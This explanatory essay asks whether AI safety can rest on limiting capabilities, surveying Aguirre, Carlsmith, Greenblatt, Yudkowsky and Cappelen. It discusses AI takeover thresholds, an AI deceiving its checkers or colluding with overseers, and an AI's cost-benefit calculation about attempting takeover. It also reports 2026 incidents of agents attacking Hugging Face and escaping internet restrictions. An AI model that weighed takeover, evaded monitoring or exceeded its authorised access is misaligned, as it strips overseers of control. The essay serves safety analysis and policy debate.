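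### Keeping three properties apart

Developers may not need to reduce an AI's general intelligence if they avoid a dangerous combination of properties. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as a single system with high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (coping with many kinds of task) and high intelligence (being good at them). Aguirre thinks this combination is what makes people so effective, and what would let machines replace them. He wants governments to prevent such systems and encourage "Tool AI", which can be very capable but lacks the full combination.

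Developers could leave out generality, autonomy or high intelligence. A highly intelligent system that only designs medicines lacks generality. A general assistant that needs constant supervision lacks autonomy, so its supervisors can refuse each step. An autonomous system of modest intelligence might run a warehouse without being able to outwit anyone.

Narrow systems come closest to having a true capability limit, because they lack abilities outside their field. Bengio and colleagues think that some of them could safely act as agents, for example by driving cars or running laboratory robots. They suggest training such a system on limited data, or transferring one skill to it from a more general model. They also mention limiting how far ahead an agent can plan, as in the one-day system. But they warn that narrow systems might work together and gain abilities that none of them has alone.

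Users can cause the same problem by combining systems. It is hard for them to add generality to a program that only does chemistry, but much easier to make a general assistant autonomous, because an ordinary program can keep sending the assistant its next instruction and approve every step without a human looking. The combined system may be less reliable than one trained to work alone, but it doesn't require a supervisor.

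Aguirre's plan relies on law as well as design. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence, while developers of more limited systems would have some protection from such claims. He also proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, which the chips themselves would partly enforce. A cap on running AI could slow down a home-made agent even if its parts were legal. But the plan also has to restrain the largest companies. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, and these companies were already devoting vast resources to adding it.

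## Weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be useful

An AI with a limit that keeps it safe has to compete with AIs that lack the limit. This need not be a problem for ordinary work. A program that translates letters or reads X-rays is far too weak to take over the world, and people still pay for it. Being useful is much harder when the job is to protect people from more powerful AIs, because that job may require abilities close to the dangerous ones. If a limited AI can't do that job, people are safe only if other developers accept the same limit.

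### The gap between two thresholds

The sweet spot that Carlsmith hopes for lies between two thresholds. Let *U* be the lowest level of ability at which an AI can do the useful job, and *D* the lowest level at which it could take over despite people's countermeasures. An AI of ability *A* is in the sweet spot if

*U* ≤ *A* < *D*

If *U* is at least as high as *D*, the sweet spot doesn't exist, because every system that can do the job can also take over.

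People can lower *U* by doing the hardest parts of the job themselves, and raise *D* by securing their computers and laboratories. They lower *D* when they put AIs in charge of more machines. Countermeasures can also include monitoring, but safety then depends only partly on the AI's limits.

Even if an AI can be strong enough to do the job but too weak to take over, developers still have to build one in that range. Suppose the job requires a time horizon of 250 hours and a takeover requires 1,000. Time horizon is a crude measure of either ability, but by that measure the gap is two doublings. Suppose also that each new model has 16 times the horizon of the one before, which is a jump of four doublings. The first model that can do the job might be barely past 250 hours or almost four doublings past it. If every position in between, measured in doublings, is equally likely, the chance that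 this model is still below 1,000 hours is 50 per cent. In general, the chance is the size of the gap divided by the size of the jump, or 100 per cent if the gap is larger.

However, nobody knows where the two thresholds are. Suppose the best guess for each could be wrong by up to one doubling in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely and the two errors independent. A job that seems to require 250 hours might then require anything from 125 to 500. Averaging over the possible errors gives the chance that the first model able to do the job is still too weak to take over.

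| Best guess of the gap | Each model doubles the horizon | Each model quadruples it | Each model multiplies it by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doublings | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 2 doublings | 96% | 83% | 50% |
| 1 doubling | 71% | 50% | 26% |
| none | 29% | 17% | 8% |

A developer whose models quadruple the horizon each time, and who expects a gap of two doublings, has a 17 per cent chance that its first useful model is already dangerous. Smaller jumps reduce the risk much more when the gap is narrow. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, the table's first column of percentages would apply to a developer that produced a new model every four months. The developer could make the jumps smaller still by testing copies saved partway through training. But building a model that is useful and not yet dangerous protects people only if the developer recognises that it has done so and stops.

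*The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, argues that AI is unlikely to get stuck for long at about the level of the best human scientists. The width of the birth canal restricted the growth of the human brain, but giving an AI ten times as much computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips. This is a good argument against expecting progress to stop by itself at a level that is both safe and useful, but it doesn't show that developers couldn't stop there.

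The arithmetic above also treats ability as a single quantity, but according to the essay, weak AIs will probably have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. If a job requires different skills from a takeover, an AI could be excellent at the job and poor at taking over. Much of the dispute about the sweet spot is over whether this is possible for AI safety research.

### Whether AIs can do alignment research safely

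AI companies hope that AIs will do much of the work of aligning more powerful AIs. Joe Rogero criticized this hope in a series of essays in 2025. He called an AI "smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to successfully rebel" an unstable equilibrium at best, and possibly a contradiction.

Rogero was responding to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt imagined AIs that outperform the best human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other work done on a computer. Rogero thinks that systems this skilled, which also work fast and run almost everywhere, might be able to take over the world.

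He also argues that such AIs would discover that their goals differ from ours. Any set of instructions contains conflicts and ambiguities, and an AI that stopped to ask about each one would get nothing done. A useful AI therefore has to be good at understanding and reconciling competing aims, and it could apply the same skill to its own goals. Alignment research would also require it to spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AIs want and why.

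Greenblatt agrees that these AIs would be a serious threat and could probably take over if people deployed them widely without strong countermeasures. He also doesn't expect them to be ignorant of their own motives. He mainly hopes to align AIs that are only just capable enough to outperform the best human experts, so that people can safely let them take over safety research. That plan relies on alignment rather than on the AIs' limits, but he also thinks people may be able to get a good deal of helpful work out of weaker AIs that they don't trust, while keeping them under control. He accepts that, almost by definition, these weaker AIs could not take over safety research completely, because handing everything to them would give them the opportunity to rebel.

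Greenblatt also doubts that an AI capable of doing research must be overwhelmingly capable at everything else. This would be true only if some skill that research requires lagged so far behind the others that by the time it was good enough, the rest were far beyond human level. He considers this unlikely, especially if developers deliberately shape which abilities their systems have.

The two men partly disagree because they mean different things by solving alignment.

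| Question | Rogero | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| What must an aligned AI be like? | It shares human values completely, even after reflecting on them | It reliably pursues its developers' aims when they hand safety work over to it |
| What do weaker AIs have to achieve? | Solve the problem for superintelligence | Help align systems slightly better than the best human experts |
| What will those weaker AIs want? | Something incompatible with what people want | Possibly nothing that leads them to scheme, particularly if developers work at it |
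| Will developers stop in the sweet spot? | No, they will rush past it | Not safely by default, but more effort would reduce the risk |

On the second question, Greenblatt's position is easier to defend, because he needs weaker AIs to help only with the next step. The stronger AIs would then help with the step after that. Even Rogero was only about 70 per cent confident that anything able to solve alignment could also defeat humanity.

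But the easier goal may not be enough if alignment depends on a few exceptional ideas. Thousands of competent AI researchers would speed up work that consists of many experiments, but they might all get stuck at the same obstacle. The threshold *U* is fairly low if the problem mostly needs labour and much higher if it needs exceptional ideas.

The definition of *D* also leaves out a danger. An AI too weak to overthrow people might still be able to give them flawed research or hide changes in the model it was helping to build. The takeover would then come later, from its successor. An AI doing this work has to be too weak to deceive the people who check it, which is a stricter requirement than being too weak to overthrow them.

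Judging by current systems, ordinary commercial training is unlikely to produce a helpful mix of abilities by default. In the tests described earlier, Astra broke into a well-defended browser and operating system, while METR's staff had models design AI evaluations and found none of them useful. Computers can easily mark skill at hacking but not judgement about research, so training may well favour hacking, the more dangerous of the two. This doesn't refute Greenblatt, who expects that developers may have to work for a better mix, and hacking alone may not be enough for a takeover.

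Carlsmith calls focusing on AIs short of superintelligence one of humanity's most promising paths. Weaker AIs have fewer strategies available, and if people can at least detect all those strategies, the problem that worries him most disappears. Like Greenblatt, he would use these AIs to improve the situation step by step. Neither relies on the AIs' limits alone, since Greenblatt mainly hopes to align them and Carlsmith also wants to oversee them.

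### An act that is both weak and decisive

Making one AI safe does not protect against a dangerous AI built by someone else. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky says that a sponge is very safe, but that building one won't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

He therefore asks for a "pivotal act", a very large action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AI that would destroy the world. His example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI. He says he wouldn't want an AI to do this, and that the example slightly overstates how powerful the act would have to be. He argues that no such act is weak enough to be safe.

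1. Two years after one developer has an AI that can destroy the world, about five others will have one too.
2. Somebody therefore has to stop all of them, including those who don't want to be stopped.
3. People can't do this with their present abilities, or they could do it now without waiting for AI.
4. It therefore takes an AI that can do things its makers could not have worked out for themselves.
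5. An AI that powerful isn't safe because of its weakness, and has to be safe for some other reason.

Yudkowsky also doubts that developers could give an AI only the abilities it needs for the one decisive act. He compares this to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, which nobody can do because every method for driving red cars also works on blue ones. The AI also could not learn the act by practising it, because people would notice before it had made a thousand failed attempts at destroying the world's chips.

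The comparison with cars is too strong as a general claim. The filtering experiments in the previous section removed most of a model's knowledge of medicine but only a little of its knowledge of biology. But a decisive act would require planning and acting in secret against opponents, and nobody knows how to remove those general skills separately.

The fourth step is the weakest because it assumes that people lack the ideas needed to stop dangerous AI, when they may mainly lack labour. Security engineers know how to find and repair many kinds of software flaw, and inspectors know how to check what a data centre is doing, but there are too few of either to do this everywhere. A million AIs with the skill of an ordinary engineer could make up the shortage while doing only things that people can understand. However, they would still need permission to enter the data centres, and ordinary skill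 would not get it from a government that refused.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that a single actor cannot safely do something this large, but objects to the assumption that it has to be a single act. His example is a world with much more secure computers and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everybody, but what he calls a pivotal process if many states and companies each built part of it within their own borders.

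Critch thinks a company planning to destroy its rivals' chips would frighten them into moving faster. The company would also have to employ people willing to break laws and cross borders for the greater good, and they might one day turn on it. A process involving many institutions would happen gradually and cause less alarm, although he admits it would require a lot of coordination.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. Another reader pointed out that a system able to recognise rogue AIs would have to be complex, and that a clever AI could probably hack it.

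These are serious objections to Critch's example, but they don't show that one very powerful AI has to do everything. In a process like his, limited AIs could write secure software or help with inspections, while governments supplied the authority and their agreement provided the coverage. But the researcher Paul Christiano writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that there may be no strong consensus about the danger until it is already severe, and that even with a consensus the world might respond in a totally unproductive way.

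The effects of a decisive act also don't have to last forever. If limited AIs could help delay the first dangerous system by two years, people could use that time to look for a better solution. Yudkowsky answers that restraint by the most powerful developers only postpones the deadline, because weaker ones keep improving. The value of a delay depends on its length and on how quickly safety research advances in the meantime.

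### How long a lead lasts

In *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace warns that someone's unlimited AI would eventually overtake a limited one. But she thinks the limited AI might be almost as useful as one that shared its owners' goals, if they dealt with it in the right way, or might at least help them reach a more stable situation before it is overtaken.

The time this would take is very uncertain. Greenblatt has offered what he calls a really stupid guess, that 20 years of work by more than 100,000 AIs in parallel would be enough to find a lasting solution to alignment. If AIs worked at ten to a hundred times human speed, as Amodei assumes, those 20 years of work would take between about ten weeks and two years. But Greenblatt's guess is about AIs good enough to take over all safety research, and the limits of such AIs would no longer be enough to make them safe. Weaker AIs would presumably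 need longer.

A developer that is far enough ahead could pause and use its lead to work on safety. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was not writing on its behalf, calls this "burning a lead" in a later essay. Nobody else has to agree to the pause, but it can last only as long as the lead, and each developer racing to get ahead shrinks the others' leads. A developer can also drop out of the race altogether, but then the others continue.

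Having far more computers than a rival doesn't guarantee a long lead. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every 8 months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. If a leader stops improving and a rival's algorithms keep improving at this rate, the rival catches up as follows.

| Rival's computing power, as a share of the leader's | If the need halves every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
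|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

These times would be longer if a pause reduced the number of people and computers working on algorithms, as Carlsmith expects, and shorter if AIs did more of that research. A leader with ten times as much computing power as its nearest rival might have about two years, roughly the upper end of Greenblatt's estimate. A leader with only twice as much would have well under a year.

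### Whether rivals have to race

If no single developer's lead is long enough, several developers have to accept the limit together. Carlsmith thinks their situation may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other cooperates too. People often assume instead that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, and that the developers therefore can't accept the limit together.

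His example has two countries, yours and a rival. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if yours builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. In that last case, the resulting world is somewhere between the one you would have chosen and the one your rival would have.

Suppose you value a world led by your country at 1, a world led by the rival at 0.5, and extinction at 0. If neither country rushes and the result is halfway between the two worlds, the outcome is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. Rushing while the rival holds back is worth only 0.5, because of the greater risk of extinction. But if the rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so it is better to rush as well in the hope of being first.

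Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. With these risks, mutual restraint remains the better choice unless a country values a world led by its rival at less than about 0.11. A country that assumes its rival will race may cause the race by acting on that assumption.

The result depends on both sides believing in the danger. A government that thought the chance of extinction was 10 per cent whatever anyone did would value rushing alone at 0.9 and mutual restraint at 0.68, so it would rush. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a government would not even want an agreement. A political scientist who commented on Grace's notes made a similar complaint about people who discuss what "we" should do with AI, when politics always involves a "them".

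### What an agreement would have to cover

An agreement to build only limited AIs would need a way to detect AIs that exceed the limits. Carlsmith thinks computing power is the most promising thing to control. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and large data centres are hard to hide. Countries could build their data centres in places that others could easily attack if the agreement broke down.

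Algorithms are much harder to control, because a small team can work on them almost anywhere. Carlsmith thinks a government could restrict research on them fairly well within its own borders, but could not easily be sure that a rival state had done the same. The surveillance needed for near certainty would itself be frightening. He also worries that strict enforcement could concentrate power in one country or project, or make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian states.

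A strategy that allows some AIs and forbids others also needs somebody to judge whether each new system has the required limit. Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's secrets and keep them from its competitors. But an international inspector might pass them to a rival government, which could use them in a secret project. A total ban would avoid this problem but also give up the useful AIs that make the strategy attractive.

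Allowing limited AIs would still reduce what people give up through restraint, since they could enjoy many of AI's benefits in the meantime. Aguirre's proposal for Tool AI relies on this. Carlsmith agrees that there may be many useful systems of this kind, but he guesses that doing without the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence will be a bigger sacrifice than Aguirre hopes.

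On balance, Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build a world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the AI 2027 scenario, wants a much longer delay. In July 2026 it proposed that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

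If algorithms kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed for a given system would halve 21 times in those 14 years, to about one two-millionth of what it is now. The trend might not continue that long, especially during a slowdown. But a limit on large data centres alone would probably stop being effective before 2040, so the agreement would also have to slow research on algorithms.

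### The pauses of 2026

Developers have shown that they can stop some of their work at short notice. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic suspended parts of their work, as described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI went further in September and paused training of its top models after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026).

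| Developer | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | two weeks |
| OpenAI | its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | until 28 August |
| Anthropic | riskier environments for reinforcement learning | several weeks |
| OpenAI | other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | until it is confident in new safeguards |

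OpenAI also abandoned plans to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

These costly decisions are good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a system it considers unsafe. They are weaker evidence that developers would accept a lasting limit on their systems' abilities. The completed pauses lasted weeks, and each company decided for itself what to stop. Other developers kept going. Google presented a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, within days of OpenAI's announcement in September.

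Anthropic's policy shows that a developer's willingness to pause can depend on its competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February the company dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic was willing to burn a lead but not to drop out of the race.

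On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Any agreement on limits would require checking companies' claims about their systems, and auditors could make that easier. But the accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and its measures don't limit how capable an AI may be.

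The accord also leaves out most of the world. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a separate September agreement between the United States and China to communicate about AI incidents and hold further talks. That could help build the trust that a stag hunt requires, but neither country has promised to restrain its developers.

Open-weight models make coverage even harder. In September, the Chinese company Xiaomi said its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on an index of intelligence tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, where the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. A gap in scores doesn't convert directly into time, but if open-weight models are only months behind, a dangerous ability that a private model gains this year could be available to anyone next year. An agreement could stop developers from publishing new models, but people can keep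 running and further training the models they have already downloaded.

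## Whether safety should rest on weakness at all

Some people would refuse to rely on an AI's limit even if it met all six conditions today. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build an AI that would harm people if it could. Three philosophers have argued that measures that keep AI safe for now may make the eventual disaster worse. Neither objection depends on the limit being about to fail.

### The omnipotence test

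In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky asks developers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it. If the result would be a disaster, he thinks the design is wrong, even if the AI will never have such powers. In his view, the programmers have written something that in some sense wants to hurt them and is held back only by its ignorance and weakness, and he asks why they didn't write something else.

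An AI doesn't have to use unlimited power well to pass this test. It could notice that something strange had happened and shut itself down, or ask its users before doing anything.

Yudkowsky compares the AI to a rocket. Suppose NASA's engineers discovered that an alignment of four planets would crash their software and make the engines explode. They would treat this as a serious bug even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because correct software never blows up the rocket, and a failure in one odd situation suggests that the program handles some more general situation wrongly.

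If the one-day system would plot to seize power once it had a better memory, it may already be starting such a plot every morning and forgetting it by the next. Yudkowsky counts any search for a way to harm people as a bug, even when the developers strongly expect the search to find nothing.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers will make guesses about what an AI can't do, but he doesn't want those guesses to be "load-bearing premises" of its safety. For example, programmers might plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button. This works only if no gain comes faster than they can react. He would rather have the AI itself detect a new ability and pause until someone approves its use. He would also give it a narrow range of approved plans instead of a list of forbidden ones, so that a new ability wouldn't let it carry out a plan nobody had thought to forbid.

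These designs also depend on the AI's abilities. The AI has to notice that it has changed and judge correctly whether a plan falls within the approved range. But developers have a reason to strengthen those abilities, whereas relying on a limit for safety requires them to leave a weakness alone.

The comparison with a rocket works less well for AI systems that developers train instead of writing line by line. NASA's engineers could find the faulty instruction and correct it, but nobody knows how to train a powerful AI that would reliably pass the omnipotence test. Nobody can run the test either, so developers have to infer what an AI would do with great power from what it does with little. Limits make this harder, because a system that can't seize power has few occasions to show whether it would.

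Most people would probably fail the test as well. Few of us would trust a colleague with absolute power, but we work alongside colleagues safely, partly because none of them has it. This is fairly stable because no colleague is likely to become a thousand times more capable by next year, but an AI's developers can't count on the same being true of the AI.

If nobody can build a powerful AI that passes, the test is a good reason not to build one. It isn't a reason for developers who go ahead anyway to do without limits, and Yudkowsky doesn't suggest that they should. He thinks they can reasonably estimate an AI's abilities and base extra precautions on the estimate. For instance, they might design an AI not to want to communicate with the outside world without permission, and also put its hardware in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.

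Yudkowsky wants developers first to design an AI that would stay harmless even if every precaution, such as a Faraday cage, failed. He then wants them to assume that the design has failed and add precautions that could stop an AI with realistic powers. A Faraday cage contains an AI rather than limiting its capabilities, but the same reasoning lets capability limits serve as a second line of defence.

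### When one part outgrows another

The test is harder to apply when an AI has several parts and only one of them gains power. MIRI describes a simple agent in which one part forms beliefs about the world and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first into reporting success.

In the comments on the Arbital version of the article, a commenter whom another participant calls Paul asked whether an AI had to stay safe even if one part became all-knowing and the others did not. Paul thought this would be nice but very ambitious. He doubted that it mattered much, because he didn't expect the AI systems that design new AIs to overlook a huge gap in power. He also wasn't convinced by the argument that a system which fails when the gap is large enough might fail with the real gap, because he thought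 people could say fairly precisely how large a gap is safe.

An unnamed commenter answered that designers should plan for such gaps, and that the AI should detect when one part has got too far ahead and then limit that part or shut down. The commenter also asked Paul what would keep the AI safe if a large gap did appear. Someone else pointed out that Paul had called the situation unlikely but had not claimed it would be safe.

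Paul's approach resembles ordinary engineering, in which a bridge is built to carry a limited weight. The approach works if people can measure the load. METR's two estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differ by a factor of about 25, so measurements of AI ability are not yet accurate enough to rely on narrow safety margins. The other commenter's safeguard has the same weakness, since an AI can't shut down in response to a gap it hasn't detected. Planning for the gap still seems wiser when the safeguard is easy to add, because Paul could be wrong about how unlikely the gap is.

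### The climber who is bound to fall

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) object to a much wider range of safety measures in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. They think some AI safety measures work like the chalk, and argue as follows.

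1. *Certain failure.* AI safety will fail at some point.
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. *Common decency.* We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues call this conclusion counterintuitive and present the argument as a puzzle, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise to give up. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

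The argument allows for some luck. A climber who falls a long way onto a pillow may do better than one who falls a short way onto a spike, but longer falls are worse on average.

The argument doesn't cover every safety measure. Locking a front door does not help produce more dangerous burglars, and sterilising a scalpel does not make the next scalpel deadlier. Aircraft checklists may have encouraged airlines to use larger planes, which kill more people when they crash, but the benefits of cheap travel clearly outweigh that harm.

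### Replies to the climber argument

People who reject the certain-failure premise think safety can improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. Making disasters rarer is not enough to answer the argument, because a longer wait for the next disaster gives AI more time to become powerful. If the chance of failure is 10 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 50 years without a failure is about 0.5 per cent. But if the yearly chance starts at 10 per cent and halves each year, the chance of never failing is about 81 per cent. The premise therefore depends on whether the risk can keep falling quickly.

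Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can rest on an AI's weakness, partly because of what they call bottlenecking. Every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as the people who implement it, the regulators who set the rules, the programmers who write the safety code, or the physical device that cuts off the power. They think each of these can realistically be only so reliable. Bottlenecking refers to these limits on safety, not to limits that might slow AI down, such as shortages of computing power.

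Their other reasons are the "perfection barrier" and "equilibrium fluctuation". Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and shrinking the target further makes it harder still. Causing damage doesn't take such precision. Equilibrium fluctuation means that even if AI strengthened defence as fast as attack, the balance between them would still shift. Superman might usually be stronger than his enemy Lex Luthor, but if both keep growing stronger, a bad day for Superman does more harm the later it comes.

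These are good reasons to doubt perfect safety, but they don't show that failure is certain. People can avoid the need for ever greater precision by changing what they are trying to protect, for example by not building the most dangerous systems. Cappelen and colleagues mention that people might choose not to develop extremely powerful AI, but leave that possibility for further work.

A different reply to the getting-worse premise is to reduce the damage when a failure happens, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that repairing damage is often harder than causing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a stone, but smoothing them out would take extraordinary control, and nothing can bring back the dead. They admit that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would make a fall less likely and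 give the climber something to grab on the way down, so a higher climb might be safer overall.

Harm may also have a maximum. Once a fall is high enough to kill, more height makes no difference to the climber, and chalk at least gives her more time. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument would then apply only up to the fatal height. They doubt that harm from AI has such a maximum, because an AI could enslave and torture people instead of killing them.

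Other critics suggest that an accident more serious than the first failure might teach people more, or that the benefits of AI might outweigh the eventual disaster. Cappelen and colleagues reply that people may learn too slowly to keep up, and that nobody can reliably weigh those benefits against such a disaster. Mild incidents can also prompt caution. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far below Cappelen and colleagues' threshold for a failure, but developers still paused some of their work for weeks.

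Cappelen and colleagues have more trouble with a case they raise themselves. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the terrorist's first successful attack will then be larger, because total harm matters, not the size of the first disaster. They reply that, unlike in the example, preventing one AI accident might affect later ones, but they agree that such cases need careful weighing.

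### Limits that act like chalk

A limit on an AI's overall ability is more like a short rope that ties the climber to the ground. It keeps the AI less powerful than it would otherwise be, so the comparison premise is false for it, and Cappelen and colleagues' argument supports the limit. They list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the argument's possible consequences. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong complained that *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* overlooks pausing or halting AI, which the commenter considered the main safety measure people were asking for. The argument gives no reason to oppose a halt.

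A limit on one ability can still add to the danger if it encourages developers to keep increasing the others. Suppose a company would have stopped at its present model, but removes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and feels safe enough to continue for two years. If time horizons (the length of the tasks models can complete) double every four months, its newest model will have a horizon 64 times as long. Anyone who restores the missing knowledge will then have a much more powerful system than if the company had left it in and stopped.

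The one-day system is worrying for the same reason. If someone repaired its inability to stick to a plan, all its superhuman abilities would become dangerous at once, whereas a uniformly weak system would still be weak after one repair. So the uneven abilities that make a limited AI useful also make the loss of its limit more serious.

Even a limit on overall ability can have this effect indirectly. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI that seems safe attracts more funding, which speeds up progress. Carlsmith's sweet spot also involves using limited AIs to prepare for stronger ones. The comparison with chalk fails if this preparation actually makes a disaster less likely. Otherwise, the limited AIs will have helped people build stronger AI without preparing them for it.

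Whether limiting an AI reduces risk or only encourages developers to take more of it depends on what they do with the confidence the limit gives them. A company that restricts its systems and doesn't go on to build more capable ones is not using the limit to justify more risk.

### Layers that fail together

Safety doesn't have to rest on an AI's limits alone. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses what accident investigators call a Swiss cheese model, in which every layer of protection has holes and a disaster happens only when the holes line up. The paper describes four ways humanity might survive. In the first two, called plateaus, something prevents AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In the other two, either powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the ones that would.

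Suppose a developer has two safeguards, a capability limit and some other protection, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of cases. If nearly all the failures of both have the same single cause, they fail together in nearly 10 per cent of cases, and the second safeguard adds almost no protection.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how often a shared cause defeats every safeguard at once. In the table below, each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, and the safeguards fail independently when the shared cause is absent.

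| Chance that a shared cause defeats every safeguard | Chance that two safeguards both fail | Chance that three all fail |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 9% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

If the shared cause has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, adding a third safeguard hardly helps. Making the shared cause less likely would help much more.

Growth in an AI's ability can weaken several safeguards at once. A limit disappears when the AI gains the ability it lacked, and the same improvement may help it find a gap in its containment or deceive the people who check its work. Alignment may hold up better, since an AI that really wants what its developers intend could go on wanting it as it becomes more capable. But an AI may have seemed aligned only because it was too weak to gain by rebelling, in which case the growth that removed its limit would also reveal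 that it was never aligned.

The effect can be large even if growth does not make failure certain. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a new model is much more capable than its developers realise. If it is, each of two safeguards fails 42 per cent of the time, and if it isn't, only 2 per cent. Each safeguard then fails 10 per cent of the time overall. Even if nothing else connects their failures, both fail in about 3.6 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent if they were independent. Nearly all of those cases involve the unexpectedly capable model. If a reliable test identified every such model and the developers didn't use those models, the chance that they would use a model and both safeguards would fail would be about 0.03 per cent.

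Some limits, such as the difficulty of guessing an encryption key, don't weaken as an AI becomes cleverer. They make particularly good layers of defense, although they block only a few routes to disaster.

Safeguards can fail together for reasons other than the AI's growth. If the same tired team writes the code for two safeguards, one mistake may defeat both, which is a practical consequence of what Cappelen and colleagues call bottlenecking. Carlsmith warns that AIs used to oversee other AIs may collude with them. An overseer that is a copy of the system it watches is especially likely to share that system's motives.

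People who trust the limit might also neglect the other safeguard, which would reduce the limit's benefit but rarely remove it. If an independent limit fails 10 per cent of the time and complacency raises the other safeguard's failure rate from 10 to 50 per cent, both fail in 5 per cent of cases. That is five times the rate with proper care, but still half the rate with a well-maintained safeguard and no limit. Complacency does more damage when it also leads developers to build a more powerful system.

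### When failure is merely likely

A limit can help even if it doesn't block every dangerous plan. Carlsmith says that making it harder for a superintelligence to go rogue can still affect its incentives.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at 30. Attempting a takeover is its better option only if the chance of success is above 30 per cent. A limit on its abilities that reduces the chance from 50 per cent to 20 per cent therefore changes its decision, although an attempt would still succeed one time in five.

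The same limit would not stop an AI that valued cooperation at only 5, since even a 20 per cent chance of success would be worth taking. It would also make no difference to an AI that valued cooperation at 60, which would not have made the attempt even at 50 per cent. A partial limit changes behaviour only when an AI's motives fall between these cases, so whether it makes an AI safe depends on what the AI wants.

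A partial limit is more effective if developers also make cooperation more attractive. If the AI that valued cooperation at 30 came to value it at 45, it would need a 45 per cent chance of success before a takeover looked better. Carlsmith suggests offering AIs things useful for many goals, such as limited control over a secure group of computers. If developers don't know what an AI wants, they could promise to save a copy of it and reward it once they understand its motives better. For this to work, the AI has to believe the promise, and the reward has to depend on good behaviour that people can verify.

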